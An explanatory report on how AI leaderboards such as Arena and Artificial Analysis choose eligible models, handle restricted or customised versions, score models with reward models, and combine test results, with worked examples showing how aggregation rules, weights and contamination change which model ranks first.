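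Arena's *Product Changelog* dates the launch to 14 July 2026, and the help page, updated the next day, confirms that factuality is off by default. To turn it on, a visitor opens the filters, chooses "Corrections" and selects "Factuality". Neither the launch article nor the help page explains why it is off by default. Arena describes factuality as "starting" as a non-default setting, so it may intend to switch it on by default later. Caution would be a sensible reason for the choice, since the method is new and AI agents do the checking. Nothing suggests that any developer's interests played a part.

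Still, it is a little strange that the style setting is on by default and the factuality setting is off. Arena says its deeper worry about style is that polish may hide errors, and it presents factuality as a way to look for those errors directly instead of using style as a proxy.

### What outsiders can recompute

Arena's April 2026 policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". People can use that data to audit the method, but for the most part not the current ranking.

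LMArena says the Arena-Rank package contains the code behind every leaderboard on the site when the package was released, including the style terms, the reweighting and the confidence intervals. The public dataset of 140,000 votes contains the conversations, the results, and the length and formatting counts. With the code and data, an outsider can recalculate the ranking for mid-2025 or try different style features.

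An outsider can also compare the old and new ranking rules. In LMArena's sample output, the five models behind Gemini 2.5 Pro have scores from 1,098 down to 1,075. They would all share second place under the old rule, but the new rule uses raw ranks, which place them second to sixth.

Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, partly to protect users' privacy. The 140,000 votes in that dataset equal about 1.5% of the 9.2 million behind the text list of November 2026. They predate the converted chats, so nobody can use them to check the corrections of May 2026.

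LMArena also kept the steps that prepare the votes out of the ranking package. In July 2025, one of those steps, the filter for repeated prompts, removed about 10% of all votes. Arena's entry on anomalous voters doesn't give the threshold at which Arena discards a person's votes. Outsiders who start from the filtered data have to take these decisions on trust.

A researcher could use Arena's dataset of past scores to see whether many models jumped when a new rule took effect, but the dataset can't separate the rule's effects from those of new votes and new models that arrive at the same time. The dataset has also been out of date at least once. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the site's top ten but missing from the public data. A member of Arena's staff updated the file by hand.

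### Notice and consultation

Arena usually announces a change when it takes effect. The clearest case of advance notice is the gradual addition of older votes in May 2026. The changelog entries on method changes record no public proposal, comment period or vote, and they don't name the people who made the decision. Skipping public consultation is reasonable for many changes. For example, a filter against users who try to unmask the models would work less well if Arena published it for comment first.

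The changelog also has gaps. It has no entry for the new ranks of November 2025, which Arena called an update to its ranking methodology, even though Arena has logged "all updates to the leaderboard methodology" there since July 2025, according to its policy page. Other entries give no reason for a decision. On 12 July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

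Arena's changelog doesn't show whether some promised work was finished. Through October 2026, it listed no result from Arena's study of style in search. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues said they would soon add their adjustment for tone to every category. The changelog has no entry for that either, though they could have added it before the log began.

Arena's promises about consultation have become weaker. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, said that the organisation actively involved the community in "any modifications to the evaluation process". The April 2026 policy says that community feedback drives "many of the changes and improvements". The earlier policy also said that the site released data from the platform, while the newer one says that it releases "a fraction of the data".

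Some evidence supports the newer claim. LMArena reviewed more than 1,000 suggestions while testing the relaunched site, Arena credited its users with the raw-rank idea, and andreferretti's complaint got a quick response. But Arena doesn't link the raw-rank change to any particular suggestion, and its changelog entries don't identify who asked for the other changes or who objected. Arena wrote that it wanted "the community and our customers" to understand the new agent scores. Those customers include AI developers with models on the list, and the public record doesn't show whether a given change began with them, ordinary voters or Arena's staff.

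## Which models and versions are allowed on the list?

A leaderboard's operator first has to decide which models and versions to list. Most models come in several versions, such as an early preview, the final release and a setting that lets the model think for longer, and these can score quite differently. Arena tightened its rules after April 2025, when Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the public couldn't download.

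### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick with open weights, so anyone can download the model and run it. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog, praised the model's value for money and added in the same sentence that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena. A hurried reader could easily have mistaken this for the downloadable model's score.

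Meta labelled the Arena entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". That name was correct, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but there was no notice that the result didn't apply to the free model.

After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found the same month that this version fell in the ranking after they adjusted for style.

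In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to add the released version and update the rules. By 12 April the released version was on the list, in 32nd place. That was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*.

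It isn't clear that Meta broke a rule. heise online found no specific ban on testing customised versions, and Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions. But the policy LMSYS published in May 2024 limited the public list to models "accessible to other third parties". Developers could test other models anonymously, and only they would see the results. By that wording, Arena should not have put the experimental version on the public list.

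LMArena revised the policy later in 2025, adding rules for models reached through another company's service. That company had to disclose which models the service used and keep the service unchanged while it was on the list, and LMArena would label the entry "third-party". LMArena also promised to publish every vote behind the public ranking from July 2025, but the current policy doesn't include that promise.

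### The rules of April 2026

The rule that best fits the Maverick case is in the policy that Arena updated on 30 April 2026. It admits only models that are publicly available, and a model can qualify in four ways:

- The developer has published its weights.
- Other companies' software can use it through an API (a connection between programs), with clear prices and documentation.
- People can use it in a widely accessible service, such as ChatGPT or the Gemini app.
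- The developer releases it early on Arena itself, in Direct Chat, where a user talks to one named model.

For early release, the developer must promise in public, for example in a blog post, that everyone will get access to the model within two weeks after Arena publishes the score. It must also confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it intends to release, and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the developer misses the deadline, withdraws access or releases something different, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

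| | May 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to qualify | Weights, API or public service | The same three, plus early release on Arena |
| Votes needed | Enough for the score to settle | The same, with a minimum of 1,000 |
| Access after listing or launch | Two weeks on Arena | 30 days through the API |
| Proof that the tested and released versions match | None | Written confirmation, for early releases |
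| Votes from before release | No special label | Score marked "preliminary" |
| Advance notice of the score | One day, if the developer asked | Not mentioned |

The newer policy is stricter about which version Arena ranks but looser about timing. In 2024 a model had to be available elsewhere before it could appear on the public list, and now it can appear up to two weeks before it is available elsewhere. Arena has also added a rule that once it starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test and will publish the score. This prevents a developer from withdrawing a released model when the early votes look bad.

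The confirmation rule would have caught the experimental Maverick if Meta had used the early-release route, because Meta released a different version. But the rule relies mostly on the developer's word, and the policy doesn't explain how Arena would discover a difference. Developers may also choose a system prompt, which is standing instructions given to the model before the user's request. A system prompt can make answers longer or friendlier without changing the weights, and the policy doesn't specify whether "identical" models must have the same one.

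Meta could also have made its chat version eligible by offering it through a public API. The policy requires a listed version to be publicly available, but doesn't require it to be widely used.

### What counts as a score

The 1,000-vote minimum is fairly low. If a new model meets evenly matched opponents whose scores are well known, 1,000 votes measure its win rate to within about 3 percentage points, or about 22 Arena points in either direction. On the list of 22 November 2026, only 20 points separated first place from fifth. Arena says it typically collects more votes than this.

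The votes may also come from before the model's release, while it was on Arena under a code name. Since 18 September 2025 Arena has marked a score based on such votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but it hasn't published how many are enough. Voters don't see the model's name before or after release, so fame shouldn't directly affect their choices, but Arena warns that prompts and votes may change after launch. The group of voters can change too. In May 2026 Arena updated the score of an OpenAI image model, gpt-image-2, to reflect its "full user base", which suggests that the original score came from only some of its users.

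AutoEval, which Arena introduced in July 2026, can give a model a score before people have voted on it at all. According to Arena, this takes less than an hour, whereas human votes take days. Arena trained a reward model, an AI model that predicts which answers people will like, on millions of past votes. It then scores a new model in four steps:

1. Arena takes a real prompt from a recent battle, together with an answer that another model gave.
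2. The new model answers the same prompt.
3. The reward model gives each answer a number, and Arena turns the difference into a fractional vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the scores as usual.

The fractional vote in step 3 is

vote for A = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and σ is the function from the style regression. If the new model's answer scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.7, the new model receives 0.62 of a win. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but it compares two answers instead of two models' overall strengths.

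To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released after that. This design is sensible because the reward model couldn't have learned from votes on the models in the test. Arena then checked, across more than 40 models, how often AutoEval picked the better of two models.

| True gap in Arena points | Better model's expected win rate | How often AutoEval picked the better model |
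|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Under 50.7% | Human votes can't reliably separate the two either |
| 5 to 10 | 50.7% to 51.4% | No separate figure |
| Over 10 | Over 51.4% | More than 90% |
| Over 15 | Over 52.2% | 100% |

These are good results, but first place often depends on a smaller gap. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, which is in the range for which Arena gives no separate figure. AutoEval should easily rank Carbon above Claude Fable 5.2, which was more than 20 points behind.

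Arena also reports a correlation above 0.98 between the rankings from AutoEval and from human votes, where 1 would mean the same order. The two rankings could still disagree substantially about the top models. If Arena used Spearman's correlation, the most common kind for rankings, AutoEval could reverse the top eight in a field of 40 models and still reach 0.984, as long as it matched the human ranking for the other 32.

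Arena acknowledges that a reward model has to keep up with people's changing tastes. A model with an unusual style may be the hardest to score this way, since few past votes were on answers like its own. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted. The April policy, which predates AutoEval, doesn't cover whether a reward model's votes count towards the 1,000-vote minimum.

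### Claude Fable 5 and the votes that Arena dropped

On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards, leaving out all votes from before July. Arena didn't explain the cut-off in its changelog, but the model's suspension in June may be the reason. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June because of US export controls. On 1 July, Arena (2026) announced that the model was back and collecting votes.

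The cut-off therefore matches the model's return. It also fits the policy, which requires a newly launched model's API to stay available for 30 days. Fable 5's had been available for three. Arena probably treated the return as a new launch and restarted the 30 days. But it did not follow the policy consistently. It added Fable 5 to the search leaderboard on 15 June, during the suspension, and the July entry does not include the main text leaderboard. It is hard to see why the June votes would be unsuitable for four leaderboards but suitable for a fifth.

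Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded Fable 5 in first place on Arena's code list on 11 June, 98 points ahead of the next model.

Fable 5 also raised a stranger problem, because another model sometimes answered in its place. Anthropic screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Through the API, the user got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators dealt with this:

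- Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers, which made up about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index. Fable 5 came first. On a separate test, the entry's label included the words "Opus 4.8 Fallback".
- Vals AI, which tests models on business and professional tasks, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% and came second with the fallback. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, it scored 56% and came 94th.
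- The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests at all. Anthropic kept prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its secret questions.

Both of Vals AI's scores are correct. The higher one is closer to what people got in Anthropic's apps, and the lower one is closer to what a business got through the API if it hadn't turned on the fallback. The choice mattered a great deal for a biology lab but hardly at all for most readers, since Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%.

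### Effort, hosts and harnesses

A model's place can depend on which level of reasoning effort the evaluator lists. Gemini 4 Neon placed third on the Intelligence Index at its extra-high setting. Artificial Analysis found that at high effort it only matched Gemini 4 Carbon, at less than half of Carbon's standard cost per task. Neon's extra point over Carbon at extra-high effort therefore cost more than $2.50 per task. More effort can also lower a model's score. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at extra-high.

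A developer with several entries also has several chances at a high place. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's lists from a Chinese technology site, counted five Anthropic models in the top eight of the text list for 9–15 November, all within six points of one another. If five models were equally strong and each score had an independent margin of error of 5 points, the luckiest would on average score about 3 points above its true strength. That wouldn't overturn a 7-point lead, but it could easily decide fourth place. Arena's policy sets no limit on entries per developer, although Arena may retire older versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Sara Hooker and colleagues, argues that luck can play a similar part when developers privately test many variants and publish only the best.

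For coding, an entry usually also needs a harness, the program that lets a model read files, run commands and see the results. On Artificial Analysis's coding-agent index, Neon led Fable 5.2 by one point, but Neon ran in Google's Antigravity and Fable 5.2 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Fable 5.2 also ran at extra-high effort, while its place on the Intelligence Index came from its maximum setting. A one-point gap between two combinations of model, harness and effort setting is weak evidence of which model is better.

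Arena adds "codex-harness" to some entries on its code list, which separates models that ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, from those that didn't. In a study of 21 combinations of models and harnesses published in September 2026, Arena found that the harness could greatly change the cost even when success rates were similar. The choice of harness might therefore affect a list sorted by price more than a list sorted by success rate.

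The company that hosts a model can also matter, because hosts may run the same model with different settings. Arena hasn't always handled this the same way. In September 2025, it listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 hosted by fal.ai separately from the version provided by the model's developer, ByteDance. In August 2026, it replaced the fal.ai scores for two versions of another image model, Cosmos3, with scores from the model's own service and kept the same names.

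The same name can refer to different models at different times. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older xAI image model, grok-imagine-image, and gave the original name to the latest version. A citation of grok-imagine-image from February now appears to refer to the newer version, even though it meant the older one.

### Models that most people can't use

Google's autumn releases show how differently Arena and Artificial Analysis treat models with restricted access. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon first on the Intelligence Index with 59 points, and stated that Google was giving it only to "selected users". Carbon led by one point, and without it the top model would apparently have been Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' published methodology principles cover equal testing conditions, fairness, clear instructions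 and disclosure, but not whether the public can use a model.

Arena's rule would have required Google to let Arena's users chat with Carbon and to promise everyone access within two weeks. Sources disagree about when Carbon joined the text list. Yang (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, gives 29 October, while IT之家 reported its debut in the week of 9–15 November. IT之家's date is probably more accurate, because it published its summary the day after that week ended. Yang wrote nearly a month after the event and may have confused the model's launch with its listing.

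The dates are clearer for Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Arena added it to the text list on 30 September, and Yang reports that it took first place with 1,525 points. On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed it level with GPT-6 Astra and noted that it wasn't publicly available. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that Google was starting with a small group of testers focused on cybersecurity defence. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general access on 13 October.

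That was 13 days after the listing, so Google met Arena's two-week deadline by one day. The changelog doesn't record whether Argon qualified through early release. If it did, anyone should have been able to try it in Arena's Direct Chat during those 13 days, which doesn't fit well with what Schenck told readers. Either way, Arena's rule lets a model that most people can't get elsewhere lead the list, but only for a limited time.

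The argument for listing such models is that some leaderboard readers aren't looking for a model to buy. A government agency that wants to know what AI can do needs to know about the strongest model, even if it isn't for sale. An independent test is also better evidence than the developer's own figures. Restricted access can be a precaution, as when Google gave Carbon to cyber defenders first, and it would be odd for a leaderboard to push a developer to release a model sooner by refusing to rank it until everyone had it.

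Buyers have good reason to object. Digital Applied wrote in June, when Fable 5 was suspended, that a score for a model that customers can't reliably buy is "a marketing number first and a procurement number second". Even Carbon's price was provisional, because Google was offering a 50% discount with no confirmed end date. LeMagIT's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) adds that outsiders can hardly judge the model's quality while Google restricts access. But the developer gets publicity immediately. Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026) reported Carbon's first-place ranking the day after Artificial Analysis announced it.

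A restricted model may also change before its full release. On Arena, new votes would gradually move its score. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, and the company freezes a model's result on it when adding the model to the index. A change would not show up in that result until the company tested the model again. Arena's written confirmation and its power to remove a model address this risk directly and would be useful on any leaderboard that ranks models before the public can try them.

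## How can the same test results produce different winners?

After choosing and testing models, the operator of a benchmark leaderboard still has to turn many scores into one ranking. Different rules for combining the same scores can produce different winners. The example below uses three invented models and three tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
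| A | 95 | 50 | 50 | 65.0 (1st) | 33% (3rd) |
| B | 60 | 55 | 55 | 56.7 (2nd) | 67% (1st) |
| C | 55 | 52 | 58 | 55.0 (3rd) | 50% (2nd) |

A wins easily by mean score because its 95 on the first test outweighs coming last on the other two. Mean win rate ignores the size of a lead. It is the average, across tests, of the percentage of rivals a model beats. A gets 100%, 0% and 0%, so it finishes last.

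Both rules are reasonable. Someone who needs a model for what the first test measures should want A, and someone who needs an all-rounder would probably prefer B.

The operator can also change the winner by weighting the tests differently. Suppose the first test counts for a share w of the total and the other two split the rest equally. A then scores 50 + 45w and B scores 55 + 5w. They tie when w is 1/8, so A wins if the first test counts for more than 12.5% and B wins if it counts for less.

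### How weaker models can change the winner

Under mean win rate, the order of two leading models can depend on which other models are on the list. In this second invented example, A beats B on two of three tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 55 | 71.7 | 67% | 67% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70.0 | 33% | 78% |
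| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | – | 44% |
| D | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58.0 | – | 11% |

C and D lose to B on every test and beat A only on the third. When they join, A still beats everyone on two tests and nobody on the third, so its win rate stays at 67%. B's win rate rises to 78% because it beats both newcomers on every test. B takes first place, although neither A's nor B's test scores have changed. If only C had joined, A and B would have tied at 67%.

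The mean score doesn't have this problem, because A's average doesn't depend on C or D. But it adds up numbers that may not be comparable, since a point on one test may be much harder to gain than a point on another.

### Rules on other leaderboards

Stanford's HELM, a suite of tests for language models, has used both rules. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), HELM began with mean win rate because its tests used different metrics, and averaging numbers on different scales is problematic. In 2025 a newer edition, HELM Capabilities, used the mean score instead. HELM's team explained that mean win rate depends on which models are on the list and is sensitive to small differences in scores. If ten models are within one point of each other on a test, an extra half-point can lift a model past several rivals and raise its win rate more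 than a 30-point lead over one rival on another test.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely downloadable models from 2023 to 2025, used averages throughout. From June 2024 it first rescaled each test so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Rescaling scores so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score stays at 100 can change which model wins. On a test with two options per question, guessing gets 50% right, so a score of 80 becomes 60. With four options, guessing gets 25% right, so a score of 50 becomes about 33. Suppose one model scores 80 on the two-option test and 50 on the four-option test, while another scores 70 and 62. The second model has the higher raw average, 66 to 65. After rescaling, the first model leads by 46.7 to 44.7, because each raw point on the two-option test now adds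 more to the average than a raw point on the four-option test.

MTEB ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare it. MTEB first ranked them by average score and now uses the Borda count, an election rule. On each test, the last-placed model gets no points, the next gets one, and so on. In the first invented example, B gets 4 points, C gets 3 and A gets 2. When no scores are tied, the Borda count gives the same order as mean win rate, so HELM and MTEB have moved in opposite directions.

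| Leaderboard | Rule | Does the size of a lead count? | Can a new model reverse two others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, originally | Mean win rate | No | Yes |
| HELM Capabilities, 2025 | Mean score | Yes | No |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, from June 2024 | Mean of rescaled scores | Yes | No |
| MTEB, current | Borda count | No | Yes |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Weighted mean | Yes | No |

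### Inside the Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted mean of nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, and version 5.0.1 uses the same weights.

| Test | Weight | What models do | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects with many source files | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office workflows across several apps | Gemini 4 Argon |
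| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complex jobs through typed commands | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research workflows | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2 | 10% | Research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recalling facts without inventing them | Claude Opus 5.5 |
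| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Expert reasoning and knowledge questions | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Six models led at least one test, and none led more than three. Overall, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57.

A lead on a weighted mean is the sum of the leads on each test, multiplied by their weights:

lead of A over B = Σᵢ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of test i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' scores on it. Opus 5.5 was 4 points ahead of Astra on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science (59% to 63%). Moving one percentage point of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would therefore cut Opus's overall lead by 0.08 points, and moving 12.5 percentage points would erase a one-point lead. That is a big change for one pair of tests, but smaller changes to several weights at once could have the same effect.

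The index also depends on a choice of scale that the published weights don't show. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage, and Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2,000. An extra 100 Elo points therefore becomes 5 percentage points, which adds 0.75 points to the index at the test's 15% weight. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same 100 Elo points would add 1.5 index points, with the listed weight unchanged. Gemini 4 Neon scored 1,700 Elo points on this test and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,609, a gap worth about 0.7 index points, which is most of Neon's one-point lead on the index.

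A total can also hide large differences between a model's category scores. Raschka, who publishes a guide to the index, lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Its total is 26.0, which describes none of these very well. If knowledge work counted for half and the other three categories shared the rest equally, the total would be about 31.

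Artificial Analysis uses different weights for different readers. In addition to its general index, it has separate indexes for particular professions. The one for finance and accounting gives 30% of the weight to AA-Briefcase and 25% to business questions from AA-Omniscience.

### What moved when the index changed

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, counting minor updates. Version 4.0 gave four categories 25% of the score each. In June, version 4.1 raised the share for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a job, to 34% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also dropped a test of following instructions because the best models all scored too high for the test to separate them. The share for agentic tasks fell to 30% in September. In October the company renamed the category "knowledge work", changed its tests and returned its share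 to 25%.

The September changes affected GPT-6 Astra most. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the new model 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page from about that date, ranked it eighth of 202 models in its class. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which put Astra second, four points ahead of Sol. In version 4.3, released on 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied.

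Most of the difference between Astra and Sol under version 4.2 came from five tests whose results Artificial Analysis had described. One of them, AA-Omniscience, has two parts with separate weights. The last two columns below show Astra's lead or deficit on each test multiplied by that test's weight, after converting Elo points with the formula above.

| Test | Astra compared with Sol | Weight before and after | Index points before | Index points after |
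|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office tasks) | About −80 Elo | 20%, 10% | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| AA-Briefcase | About +85 Elo | 0%, 15% | 0 | +0.6 |
| GDP.pdf | +5 | 0%, 10% | 0 | +0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding invention | +41 | 4%, 5% | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | +4 | 8%, 10% | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +6 | 12%, 10% | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Total, before rounding | | | +1.9 | +3.8 |

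Astra gained about 1.9 points on Sol from these rows alone, with 1.1 from the two new tests and 0.8 from new weights on old results. These figures are approximate because the company also adjusted its Elo scales that week. Astra had also slipped by two or three points on a customer-support test, and version 4.2 cut that test's weight from 14% to 5%.

Artificial Analysis gave sensible reasons for the changes. It wanted harder and more realistic tasks, and it removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, because top models had little room left to improve on it. It also wanted more private tests, whose questions or answers developers can't see, to make the index harder to game. Private tests' share of the index doubled to 40% in version 4.2, then rose to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.

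The company wrote that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent launches, but it released version 4.2 one day after its report on Astra. Nothing suggests that it meant to help OpenAI, since it had been planning these tests for months and Anthropic led the index at the next major revision. But a reader who checked the index on 3 September would have concluded that Astra was no better than the model it replaced, and on checking again four days later would have found Astra tied for first place.

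Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost ground under version 5. On 30 September, under version 4.3, Artificial Analysis scored it at 53, level with Astra and one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Under version 5, Argon scored 50, Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. The revision also widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model from 3 points to 12. A government that wanted to know how far open models lag behind would have got two very different answers within a few weeks.

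Some revisions barely affect the rankings. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade some answers and found that the rankings stayed largely the same. In November, it regraded every model on the physics test for version 5.0.1. The regrading probably explains why Carbon and Opus 5.5 each rose by one point between late October and mid-November, leaving their order unchanged.

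### Two groups of voters, one set of results

Rankings based on votes have a similar problem, with voters in place of tests. The Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses gives each AI model a single strength score for all voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can miss, using an example with two invented groups of voters and six AI models, a to f.

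In the first group, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second group has ten equal blocs, each with a different ranking. In this group, 50% of people rank a first, 30% rank b first and 20% rank c first, and everyone ranks f fourth.

For any two models, 60% of people in each group prefer the one that comes earlier in the alphabet. A ranking built from these pairwise results is therefore a, b, c, d, e, f for both groups. Suppose people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. Everyone in the second group finds their favourite among a, b and c, but 40% of people in the first group find only the three models they like least. A list of a, b and f would serve that 40% much better and still contain the majority's favourite.

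Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability to detect such cases. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it,

share of users who prefer that model to all k on the list ≤ 1/k

The limit for a top three is one third. In the first group, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, so a top three of a, b and c fails. A top two of a and b passes because the limit for a top two is 50%. A top three of a, b and f also passes because everyone's favourite is on it. A ranking is stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all pass.

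They also propose a way to build such a list. It works in rounds:

1. The site asks a sample of users to compare pairs of models, choosing each pair partly on the basis of earlier answers.
2. It picks a small set of models that represents as many of those users as possible.
3. It sets aside the users who are now well represented and repeats the process with the rest, until the list is full.

To get a full ranking, the site can either join lists of increasing length or add one model per round. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a limit on how badly joining lists can fail, but the limit is very loose. For a single list of k models, the limit on the share of dissatisfied users is about 16 times the 1/k that local stability allows. For a top ten that is 160%, so the proof guarantees nothing. Joining lists that double in length raises the factor to about 64.

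The methods did far better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models from Arena's public set of 140,000 votes and treated each of the 20 largest categories of prompts as a group of users with similar tastes. They simulated three levels of disagreement within the groups. With the least disagreement, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the condition for its top four and top five. At the middle level, it failed only for its top five, and with the most disagreement, it didn't fail for any length of list. Both new methods met the condition for every length of list at all three levels.

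This is decent evidence that a single ranking can leave out a large minority, but the users in it are simulated. Real people don't divide neatly into coders and poets, and the same person may want both terse code and long stories. The method would also be hard to run on Arena, because each user would have to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the length of the list, and the site couldn't use the votes it has already collected. A stable top three also doesn't show which model is best, since the third model may be there because 40% of people love it, even if everyone else strongly dislikes it.

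### How easily can a developer buy first place?

The aggregation rule also affects how much a developer can gain by training a model on the test questions. Gordienko and colleagues treat this as bribery in an election, with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. Training on a test "bribes" that voter to rank the developer's model first. They ask how many tests a developer would have to train on to top the ranking.

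They used HELM's scores for 22 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. For each model, they assumed that training on a test would raise its score on that test to 100%, and calculated the smallest number of tests it would have to train on to rank first. The table gives the median across models.

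| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model wins if, compared with each rival in turn, it ties or does better on at least half of the tests. Mean win rate was clearly the hardest rule to manipulate on both suites because it doesn't count the size of a lead, so someone trying to cheat can't make up for many small losses with a few huge wins.

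In an invented example, suppose models are ranked by average score on 57 tests, and a middling model averages 50% while the leader averages 65%. The middling model is 855 points behind in total, and each test it trains on adds 50, so it must train on 18 tests to overtake the leader. Now suppose models are ranked by win rate, and the middling model beats half of its 21 rivals on each test while the leader beats 90%. Training on a test raises the middling model's win rate there from 50% to 100% and takes one win from the leader, so it must train on 42 tests.

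A typical model has no realistic chance of first place, though, so the models near the top matter more. The evidence for mean win rate is weaker for these models. Under the mean score on MMLU, 14% of models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% under mean win rate. With 22 models, that is three models compared with one, which must be the model already in first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 0.98% under the mean score, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Among models near the top, pairwise majority did at least as well as mean win rate.

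Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to corrupt is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every such problem quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because they found the exact answer for all 4,507 models with standard software.

The calculation makes cheating look easier than it is, because leaked questions may raise a score only partly, and training on them can make a model worse at other things. The rules also have drawbacks. Under mean win rate, weak models can reverse the order of two leaders, and pairwise majority can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

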